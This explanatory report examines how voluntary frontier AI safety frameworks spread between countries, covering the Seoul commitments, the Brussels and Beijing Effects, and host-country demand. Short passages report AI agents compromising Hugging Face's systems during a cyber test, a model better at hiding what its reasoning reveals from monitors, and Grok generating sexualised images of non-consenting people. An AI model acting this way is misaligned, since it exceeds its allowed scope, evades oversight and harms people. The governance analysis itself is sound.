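# Voluntary AI safety frameworks across borders and the role of host-country demand

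## Voluntary AI safety frameworks and how they cross borders

A voluntary AI safety framework is a set of safety practices that a company or government adopts without being legally required to. The best-known type is the frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it tests its most capable ("frontier") models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do if a model reaches certain levels of ability. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and introduced the idea of such policies. Nine belong to American companies, and the others belong to Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada.

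On the page where it logs each revision of its policy, Anthropic (2026) writes that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and that it hoped other companies would draw on its example. Policy documents have certainly spread across borders, but it is much less clear whether the practices take hold in a new place and last after the people who promoted them have moved on.

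### What a frontier safety framework contains

METR divides the contents of these policies into nine elements and counts how many of the twelve companies include each.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Policies, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protection | 9 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often it tests a model | 9 |
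| Full elicitation | How testers draw out everything a model can do, so that results do not understate it | 7 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and barriers to misuse | 12 |
| Weight security | Protection against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 11 |
| Halting deployment | Conditions for withholding a model | 9 |
| Halting development | Conditions for stopping work on a model | 8 |
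| Accountability | Oversight from inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updating | How it revises the policy | 12 |

The thresholds matter most because they connect a test result to an obligation. In the version of its policy that METR examined, Anthropic set one at the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate-level technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. xAI's criterion for release is that a system answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level, before launching the model. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) extended that review to large-scale use inside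 the company for models that could greatly speed up AI research, since such models can do harm before anyone outside has access to them.

Voluntary AI safety frameworks differ more than their shared name suggests. METR finds no capability thresholds in the policies of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, so two of the three policies from outside the United States, Cohere's and Naver's, don't specify what measured level of capability would oblige the company to act. Cohere's policy covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are serious but mostly not the kind of catastrophe Anthropic had in mind.

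### One threshold, from test result to action

One example is OpenAI's model Astra, which is covered by the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It considers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented danger, in which case the safeguards must be in place during development.

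Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level.

OpenAI staff run automated tests on each model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, asks for deeper study if it is unsure, and assesses the safeguards. The group can only make recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision with oversight from a board committee.

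On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and it began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps). Later that month, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI estimated that continuous monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

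OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) provided fuller evidence on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that were not yet public. In assessments led by human experts, it also built a chain of attacks that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI rated the model Critical and judged its new safeguards sufficient. It released Astra two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and at first reserved the most advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers.

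The threshold had expensive consequences, though it is harder to say how much of this the framework caused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for urgency. One is the early evidence on Astra, and the other is an incident in which other OpenAI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI also judged its own compliance throughout. The 2025 text contained no Critical standard and committed OpenAI to stop until it had one. OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some smaller-scale training continued under tighter controls. Whether that was compatible with the word "halt" depends on when OpenAI, with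 no outside say, considered its new standard good enough.

### Three kinds of voluntary instrument

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI writes it, interprets it and can change it at any time, though it may be criticized for doing so.

A multi-company pledge is a shared text that several firms sign, often at the invitation of governments. No signatory can change the text alone, but each decides what it must do to keep the pledge.

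Governments, or an international body acting for them, run reporting and testing schemes. In a reporting scheme, such as the G7's Hiroshima scheme, they collect developers' answers to a common set of questions. In pre-release testing, a government body examines a model before the public can use it. Unlike welcoming a pledge, testing requires skilled staff and access to the model.

These instruments rely on one another. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August included a plan for government agencies to test Astra, and the most widely signed pledge is largely a promise to write a company policy.

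### The Seoul commitments

That pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 at the AI summit in Seoul. The copy in AGORA's archive of AI governance documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies joined later: 01.AI and MiniMax from China, and Magic and NVIDIA from the United States. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that names were last added in February 2025.

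Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the following summit, in France. Eight numbered paragraphs describe what the company should do, and the first five cover risk management. Under those five, the company assesses its models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explains how it will keep risks below them, and sets out what it will do if a model reaches one. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, the company does not develop or deploy the model. It also keeps investing in its ability to carry out these commitments.

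The sixth paragraph requires the company to assign responsibilities and resources. The last two require it to report publicly on how it carries out the commitments, and to explain what part outsiders play in assessing the risks and checking its adherence. It may withhold information if disclosure would increase risk, or if the information's commercial sensitivity is out of proportion to the public benefit of releasing it. There are no penalties and no inspector. A signatory may change its approach as the science develops, provided it publicly explains why.

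The text refers to governments chiefly as "home governments", meaning those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. A home government may evaluate models, advise on thresholds and receive details too sensitive to publish. A government whose citizens merely use the model has no comparable role. It might qualify as one of the "trusted actors" with whom a company shares information, or as a body that the home government considers appropriate, but others would decide that. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed at the same summit to work on shared risk thresholds, but this agreement among governments gave none of them the right to demand anything from a developer.

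### From company policies to legal duties

The Seoul text generalised what a few firms were already doing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that three signatories had detailed policies before the summit: Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework). AGORA's entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) dates OpenAI's first version to 18 December 2023. Nine more companies had introduced similar policies by the end of 2025.

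Legislators then drew on the company frameworks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the rules for advanced models under the European Union's AI Act. The Californian law requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, so for them these frameworks are no longer wholly voluntary. Some developers now keep two sets of documents. OpenAI (2026), for example, published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

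The original policies kept changing. Google DeepMind issued a third version in September 2025, which added the risk of harmful manipulation, and in April 2026 it introduced lower warning levels to catch less extreme risks sooner. Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the commitment to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. It argued that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that a careful company that stopped alone would fall behind, lose its ability to do safety research and leave the lead to less careful ones. Anthropic kept its existing protections but moved some of the more demanding future ones into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

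Williams and Freund came to support the new version on balance, partly because the old promise had always contained an escape clause. But they worry that other companies will use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

### Home, host and persistence

That worry is about what happens to copies of a framework when the original changes, and three terms make it easier to discuss. A lead developer is a company that builds some of the most capable models and writes a framework that others follow, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The home country is where the developer or government that originated a framework is based. A host country is one where somebody adopts a framework from elsewhere, or where people use the models it covers. A country can be both. South Korea is a home country for the Seoul pledge, which it helped to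 originate, and a host country when Naver adopts a type of policy that began in California or when Koreans use an American model.

Adoption on paper means endorsing or copying a framework without doing what it describes. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published documents, lists six organisations, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that agreed to the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework. Other cases are borderline, such as IBM, which summarised its existing AI governance practices but did not publish a framework for severe risks.

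Persistence, the survival of a framework over time, has three senses, and a framework can survive in one while it fails in another.

The simplest way to check whether a voluntary framework has lasted is to see whether its text is still published. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in publication since September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. But Anthropic removed the pause commitment during that time, so it is also necessary to check which provisions survived.

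Persistence of conduct means that the adopter keeps doing what the text requires. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal, and these are small faults. In response to the missed deadline, it lengthened the interval to six months, which brought the requirement closer to its actual practice.

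Persistence of effect, meaning that the framework continues to reduce risk, is the hardest to establish. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests that tried to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The improvement appears to result from the stronger protection that the Critical rating required, but OpenAI ran the tests itself and might have done much of the same work without a framework. OpenAI also found that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, which makes it harder to monitor.

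Developers build model-level safety measures, such as refusals of harmful requests, into the model itself, so these measures apply wherever they sell it. Deployment-level measures, such as testing in a local language or reporting incidents, exist only if somebody carries them out in the country where the model is used.

That second type depends heavily on who wants the framework in the host country. The originator can promote it (push), or the adopter can ask for it (pull). So far it has mostly been push, from a few companies and from the governments that convened the Seoul summit. But originators can lose interest, or revise their promises as Anthropic did. If the originator stops pushing, a framework may stay in use abroad because of host-country demand, which is the willingness of a host's government, firms, customers or public to ask for a framework and accept some burden to have it.

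## How a framework spreads from one country to another

Frameworks spread from one country to another in four main ways. In market reach, foreign companies that sell into a large market end up following its rules elsewhere too. In host pull, a government or its firms ask for a foreign product or system, and the rules come with it. Companies and regulators also imitate their peers, and governments promote their own frameworks abroad. A signed document looks much the same whichever of these produced it, but knowing who acted first and who would object if the adopter stopped following the framework helps to tell them apart.

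### Market reach and the Brussels Effect

In the standard account of market reach, the European Union sets a strict rule for a product, and a foreign manufacturer changes the product rather than lose its European customers. The manufacturer then finds that making one version for the whole world costs less than making two, so people in other countries get the European version even though their own governments have done nothing. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels Effect in *Exporting Standards* (2014). A de jure effect may follow, in which other governments pass similar laws, often because companies that already comply want their domestic rivals to face the same costs.

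Bradford argues that the Brussels Effect depends on five conditions, including the four described here. The market must be large compared with what the exporter can sell elsewhere. An EU rule on recyclable parts and toxic metals barely touched American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but it did affect Korean and Japanese makers with a strong European presence. The regulator needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. It must also want strict rules, because only the strictest standard displaces the others. Finally, the rules have to apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers, rather than to capital, which can move to a country with lighter regulation.

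The last condition is non-divisibility, meaning that a company cannot keep different standards in different markets, or would lose money by doing so. Sometimes the reason is legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the deal ended worldwide, although American authorities had cleared it, because two companies can't merge in only one country. Google adjusted its practices globally because it struggled to separate its European data from the rest. For chemical companies the reason was mostly cost, and Dow announced that everything it made would meet the EU's rules. DVDs and minimum wages are divisible, since DVDs carry region codes and an employer can easily pay different wages in different countries. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, adds that some firms could split their standards but prefer not to, because doing so would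 signal to other customers that they look after Europeans better.

The EU's AI Act binds companies whose systems people use in Europe. If a company also follows it in a country that doesn't require it, the Act works there as a voluntary framework. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) studied a draft of the Act and expected companies to do this for parts of it. They thought this particularly likely for medical devices and some systems that manage workers, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. Much depended on what they call early forking, where a developer has to change something fundamental at the start to comply, so keeping a second version for other markets means maintaining two sets of technology in parallel.

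If market reach spreads a practice, the practice should appear in countries that don't require it soon after the EU requires it, and mostly among companies with large European sales. The best available figures come from a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 47% of the companies that cite the Act in their governance disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. Information technology firms make up nearly 40% of that group, and American companies across all sectors make up 35%, which is roughly what one would expect if the motive were access to the European market.

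The 47% represents only about 100 foreign companies, or 3% of the sample, because just 13% of the companies had any formal AI governance framework and 53% of those cited the Act. Some of these foreign companies may be describing their legal duties, since the Act applies to any organisation whose AI systems people use in the EU, although Hajdari describes them as having no legal obligation to follow it. Citing a law is also much easier than changing a product. Only 12.4% of companies worldwide have a policy that requires a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those haven't worked out how to do it.

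Foreign legislatures have copied the Act less than its supporters hoped. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, identifies Peru as an imitator and finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and finds no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models outside the EU. It also cites Anton Leicht, a critic of this kind of regulation, who thinks repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement have weakened the Act itself. If he is right, the EU is losing some of the regulatory power that Bradford's theory requires. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) proposes a more modest alternative, in which the Act is one approach among several and regulators in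 different countries work out together how to regulate AI.

### Can a developer divide its safeguards by country?

Even if legislatures copy European rules only weakly, a developer might still apply European practices worldwide. Whether it does depends on non-divisibility, meaning how impractical it is for the developer to follow different practices in different markets. Researchers disagree about this, largely in discussing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) describes the code as non-binding guidelines that help developers demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act. When the code came out in July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that its safety and security chapter might shape what the world expects of frontier developers.

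Joel Christoph, a researcher at Harvard, doubts that the Act's influence will spread so easily. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument of April 2026, the EU's data-protection law spread because companies had to rebuild their storage, consent and data-processing systems, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. AI is different because the trained model can remain identical in every market while the paperwork varies. A provider can give European customers full risk assessments and offer the bare minimum elsewhere. Running two tiers costs little because the expensive part, building the model, is already finished. Christoph makes an exception for frontier general-purpose models. Rules on reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself, and the EU could then influence practice elsewhere if it specifies those rules early enough.

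In the summary of an October 2025 study for the ILINA Program, M. V. Iradukunda argues that the code's safety measures all apply to the model itself, not to the separate systems that other companies build on it. Because customising a model for each market is expensive, Iradukunda expects companies that sign the code to apply it everywhere.

Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than it seems, because Christoph's exception covers the models Iradukunda has in mind. Christoph's February 2026 article, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, lists the code's main duties for developers of the largest models: a safety and security framework, evaluations before release, a report on each model, and the reporting of serious incidents. Testing and other model-level measures apply wherever the model is used, but the model report goes to the EU's AI Office. A government elsewhere may benefit from the safeguards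 without learning what the tests found, and developers don't have to tell anyone there about incidents.

Developers can apply even some safeguards against misuse selectively. They can train a model to refuse a request or run a filter beside it, and they can switch a filter off for some customers. OpenAI has already varied access to a single model by limiting Astra's most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It did this for safety, but developers could use the same controls to treat countries differently.

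### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer sells one model in Europe and in many countries with no comparable rules. It has already paid to comply in Europe, and that cost is the same whatever it does elsewhere, so it doesn't affect the decision. For each safety measure, the developer compares the cost of extending the measure to every market with the cost of maintaining a less strict version outside Europe. The amounts below are invented and are in millions of euros a year.

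| Safety measure | Extend it everywhere | Keep two tiers | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full risk report | 4 | 1 | Two tiers |
| Refusals trained into the model | 6 | 15 | One standard |
| Filter running beside the model | 6 | 2 | Two tiers |

Extending the report costs €4 million because the developer must answer questions from more regulators and reveal more to competitors. A shorter version for other countries costs only €1 million to prepare. The refusals would drive away customers worth €6 million, but a second model without them would cost €15 million because it would need its own training, tests and security. The filter would lose the same €6 million in sales, so the developer turns it off by country for €2 million.

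A developer that had to use one policy for every measure would pick a single global standard, which costs €16 million, over two tiers, which cost €18 million. If it chooses separately for each measure, it pays only €9 million by exporting the refusals and keeping the full report and the filter for Europe. So Christoph and Iradukunda can both be right about the same company, and it matters to a host country which measures are exported and which stay in Europe.

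The result would change if competitors with fewer refusals began to take customers and the expected loss rose from €6 million to €20 million, because building the laxer model would then be worthwhile. A host government can also change the calculation. Suppose one outside Europe insists on the full report before it will sign a contract that would bring the developer €5 million in profit. Keeping the two-tier policy for reports would now cost €6 million, including the lost contract, so the developer would extend the full report to countries outside Europe. But the developer could also try to give the full version only to that government, which is one reason demand from a single country may do little for its neighbours.

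In his February article, Christoph proposes that the AI Office require a standard summary of each evaluation, which would make the paperwork easier to extend to other countries. The summary would state which version of the model the evaluators tested, how much access they had, what methods they used to draw out its abilities, and which dangers they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge the result without ordering its own test. If each country designs its own form, a company may have to prepare five different packages.

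Christoph thinks that demand for this already exists and that the bottleneck is a shortage of agreed methods and qualified evaluators. His evidence is that safety institutes from ten jurisdictions are coordinating their work and that frontier labs have asked for clearer guidance. This shows interest among governments that already have an institute, most of them rich, but is only weak evidence of demand elsewhere. Christoph also expects that countries hoping to build an AI industry may prefer their own systems even if they cost more.

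### Host pull and the Beijing Effect

The host country plays almost no part in the Brussels Effect. *The Beijing Effect* (Erie and Streinz, 2021) gives it a much larger one, explaining China's influence on data rules in developing countries by a combination of push factors from China and pull factors from the host. The paper rejects the common explanation that China simply exports authoritarianism along with its technology.

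A framework usually starts to spread when a government wants fibre-optic cables, data centres or cameras for a "smart city", and Chinese companies offer good equipment at a fairly low price. The equipment affects who can collect, store and see data, so it brings a set of practices with it. The government may also write laws that resemble China's. Erie and Streinz, in *Understanding China's Growing Influence in Global Data Governance*, give the example of Vietnam, which borrowed from China's 2017 cybersecurity law.

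They trace the pull to the host government's ambitions for a digital economy and for "data sovereignty", meaning government control over data inside the country and across its borders. On the push side, China argues for data sovereignty in international bodies and has started its own forums, such as the World Internet Conference. Push and pull reinforce each other, because China's growth makes it easier to believe that a country can control data tightly and still prosper.

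A host country can ask for control over its data and still end up dependent on its supplier. Erie and Streinz base part of their account on interviews in Pakistan between 2017 and 2020. They conclude that data sovereignty is mostly an illusion for developing countries, because Chinese firms supply much of the infrastructure and the Chinese Communist Party has varying degrees of influence over those firms.

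Host countries sometimes refuse foreign technology too, as India did when it banned 59 Chinese apps. Even a new legal regime can hinder a foreign supplier if somebody is willing to use it. In February 2020 a São Paulo court suspended the announcement of a plan to install facial recognition cameras in the city's metro, citing a data-protection law that had not yet come into force. Huawei was expected to bid for the project. In March 2021 the state's governor vetoed a bill that would have allowed the installation.

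The Beijing Effect is an imperfect model for AI safety frameworks because host governments wanted infrastructure and control, and the rules came with them. A country that buys a cheap, capable model may get its developer's safety practices in the same way, even if no one there wanted them. If another supplier then offers a lower price and weaker practices, the government has no particular reason not to switch. Stronger evidence of host-country demand would be a government writing a safety test into a purchasing contract, paying local staff to run it, or rejecting a model that fails it.

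### Promotion by governments

A government can promote its framework abroad without waiting for market forces to spread it or for another country to ask for it. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to promote its model through international institutions and perhaps through trade rules. Bradford also lists technical assistance and training as methods. She points out that the EU publishes detailed rules in many languages, and that a small administration can copy these more easily than general principles it would have to interpret itself.

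China does something similar. DFRLab (2026), a research group that studies digital policy, describes how the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of digital projects abroad, has expanded since 2023 from cables and telecoms networks to AI governance diplomacy, standard-setting and training. These activities can create demand in a host country where there was none, for instance when officials return from a course wanting what they saw. They can also produce a signed agreement and little else. To tell which has happened, researchers can watch what the host country does once the money or diplomatic attention stops.

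Promotion can also fail at the start. The organisers of the Seoul summit approached Chinese companies beforehand because they thought a pledge without China would be of limited use, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). Only Zhipu signed at the summit, but seven months later 17 Chinese companies signed their own pledge, which closely resembled Seoul's.

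### Imitation and China's AI Safety Commitments

Imitation happens when a company or regulator sees how its peers handle a problem, takes that as the normal way to do it, and copies the wording or the method. It requires no foreign market or sponsor. The expected evidence is shared phrases and references to the original, with no customer or foreign law that required the copy.

The Chinese pledge, called the AI Safety Commitments, is the best test of this so far. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu were among the companies that signed it on 24 December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance, which launched the pledge, is a trade body that works closely with CAICT, a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists the main promises. The companies agreed to fund dedicated safety teams and test their models, including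 by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also agreed to strengthen the security of their data, software and hardware, be more open to outside oversight, and study the safety of advanced systems such as agents and robots.

Singer found that the Chinese text's wording was similar and sometimes identical to that of the Seoul commitments, and concluded that they had probably inspired it directly. Both include red-teaming for severe threats and openness about what models can and can't do. The Chinese text goes further on data and infrastructure security and has a specific line on open-source models, where companies such as DeepSeek are especially competitive. It puts less weight on thresholds, which are the core of the Seoul text. Singer suggests that such red lines may have seemed too restrictive to a government that was trying to encourage AI after an earlier crackdown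 on technology companies.

This difference matters more than the shared phrases because the threshold is what obliges a company to act on a test result. Naver and Cohere also left thresholds out, perhaps because they are the hardest part of a framework to copy. A company needs skilled testers to know when a model has reached a threshold, and must be willing to delay a product when that happens.

Singer reads the pledge as a sign of convergence. He says China often launches a domestic version of an idea, in the Party's own language, shortly before joining the international one. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI safety summit, in November 2023. He also takes the ministry's backing seriously, because recommendations and a pledge from the same industry alliance in 2019 and 2020 later formed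 a basis for Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Voluntary texts in China may therefore shape later binding rules.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, thinks this reading mistakes shared vocabulary for shared aims. In March 2025 China's internet regulator released standards on AI safety, and 10 of the pledge's 17 signatories had contributed to them. The standards list 31 main risks for developers to guard against, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Red-teaming here means keeping a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updating it every month. A body involved in drafting the standards also helped write a set of sample questions that treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

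Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and replied that the government was working hard to preserve every group's culture. Alibaba's model suggested some but also promoted the government's own programmes. A model must meet the regulator's standards before its developer can legally launch it in China, so a signatory that promises to red-team its models is partly promising to censor them.

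Colville shows convincingly that the same word covers different work in the two countries, but not that Chinese testers ignore catastrophic risks. The companies would have to satisfy the internet regulator whether or not they had signed a pledge, and they could also test whether their models help with chemical weapons. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Chinese institutions that check models both for damage to China's national image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals, though it says the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

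### What the signatories did next

CAICT quickly followed up by asking the companies to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, so that it could compile good practice for the industry. Concordia AI reports that the request referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and encouraged companies to share their own methods for evaluating risk. This is direct evidence of imitation. The companies also had a reason to take part whatever they thought of the foreign policies, because a body under their own ministry had chosen those policies as examples and was asking for results.

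The pledge got a second round at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek, the best-known signatory of the first round, was missing from the second, and that none of the three Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments by then had fulfilled them. METR's December 2025 count still included no Chinese policy. Companies may have done safety work privately or reported it to CAICT, but they had not published the document that the Seoul commitments called for.

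The most substantial Chinese framework came from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory. Working with Concordia AI, the lab published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework to coincide with the July conference, together with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered risks that had received little attention in China, such as strategic deception by models and help with weapons of mass destruction. The lab ran them using Inspect, software from the UK's AI Security Institute, so it borrowed a working method from abroad as well as vocabulary. But the framework doesn't bind the companies that build most of China's leading models.

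### China's AI safety association

The second round of commitments took place under the name of a new organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched it in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that Britain, the United States and others had set up to study AI risks.

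Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews, trace the association to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. Invitations to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signatures on an international statement on extinction risk gave the subject more standing in China. After Britain and the United States created their institutes, well-connected Chinese experts built a version that suited China's political system. It joins existing institutions in a network, so the government didn't have to choose one of them.

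Unlike the British and American institutes it copies, which test models, CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Some of its members run their own tests, but the association itself had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website when AI Frontiers examined it after the July conference. An official from China's main economic planning agency has publicly confirmed that the government backs it. Singer and colleagues think the government does so mainly to take part in global discussions, and less out of concern about catastrophic risk.

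That makes the association unusually dependent on foreigners. In March 2025 the United States put one of the association's founding members, the Beijing Academy of AI, on a trade blacklist. The listing doesn't forbid American researchers from talking to the academy, but it gives them a reason to be cautious.

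## What host-country demand is and why it may be needed

Host-country demand means that people in the host country ask for a safety framework and give something up to have it. A framework is more secure if somebody there wants it for their own reasons. China's AI safety association, by contrast, mainly exists to talk to foreigners, so it would have little to do if they stopped engaging with it.

Demand differs from approval in that the host country will accept some disadvantage to get what it wants. If a health ministry asks a developer for test results but signs the contract without them, it would have liked the results but did not demand them. Demanding them may mean paying more, waiting longer, accepting a worse product or quarrelling with the developer's home government.

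Demand also has to be for specific measures, because a country may badly want one measure in a framework and care little about the rest. Nobody can check the claim that "India wants AI safety" without knowing who in India wants which measure and what they would give up for it.

### Need, endorsement, capacity and demand for AI

A country needs a framework if it would be worse off without one, whether or not anyone there has noticed. *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (Leicht, 2026) argues that AI misuse may do its earliest and worst damage in middle powers, roughly the advanced economies outside the United States and China. Criminals see their rich populations as targets, and their governments pay less attention to AI and may build defences too late. If this is right, these countries have a strong need for frameworks but little demand for them. Lack of information weakens demand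 further, because officials without it can't easily tell what protection to ask for. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (Chatham House, 2026) reports that most decision-makers, apart from the few with access to the most powerful models, lack the data, tools and networks to prepare for the next cyber crisis.

Endorsement is public approval of a text, and it can require as little as a signature. In February 2026, about 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration on AI in New Delhi. CEPA's *AI Summitry Growth Beats Safety* notes that the declaration creates no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability, so a government could sign it without agreeing to do anything difficult.

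Capacity is the staff, money, model access and legal powers needed to apply a framework or check that others do. Demand can exist without it. Schwab and colleagues found that Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had drafted the only laws outside the EU that would require developers to evaluate their models, assess systemic risks and report incidents. None had passed by the end of July 2026. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe universities across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America that lack advanced computers and specialist teachers, so there might be few people to carry out even a popular law.

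Demand for AI itself is the kind most easily mistaken for demand for a safety framework, because the same ministers often express both in the same speech. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, Leicht suggests that a country could build data centres that the leading developers need and ask in return for guaranteed access to their models, on terms at least as good as American customers get. This would be expensive, but the country would be asking for the models, not for a safety framework. A government that wants a model this much has more to lose by insisting on a safety test, although a developer may also be reluctant to lose such a large customer.

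### Signs of demand

Since demand involves a cost, the best evidence is what the party asking has already spent or given up.

| Sign | Cost to the party asking | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Banning or refusing a model that fails a test | Loss of the service | Strong |
| Paying for staff to test models | Public spending | Strong |
| Safety terms in a purchasing contract | A higher price or fewer suppliers | Strong if buyers enforce them |
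| Customers asking a supplier for test results | Time, and possibly a worse deal | Strong if they would switch supplier |
| Asking to take part in another government's tests | Some staff time | Moderate |
| A draft law | Political effort, with most costs arising after it passes | Moderate |
| Signing a declaration or publishing a strategy | Almost none | Weak |

In December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, including children. Governments responded with an unusually clear signal. *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (Hodes, 2026) lists what they did. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, the social network that carries Grok, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images or face legal action. India demanded compliance reports. xAI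 then blocked such images in jurisdictions where they are illegal.

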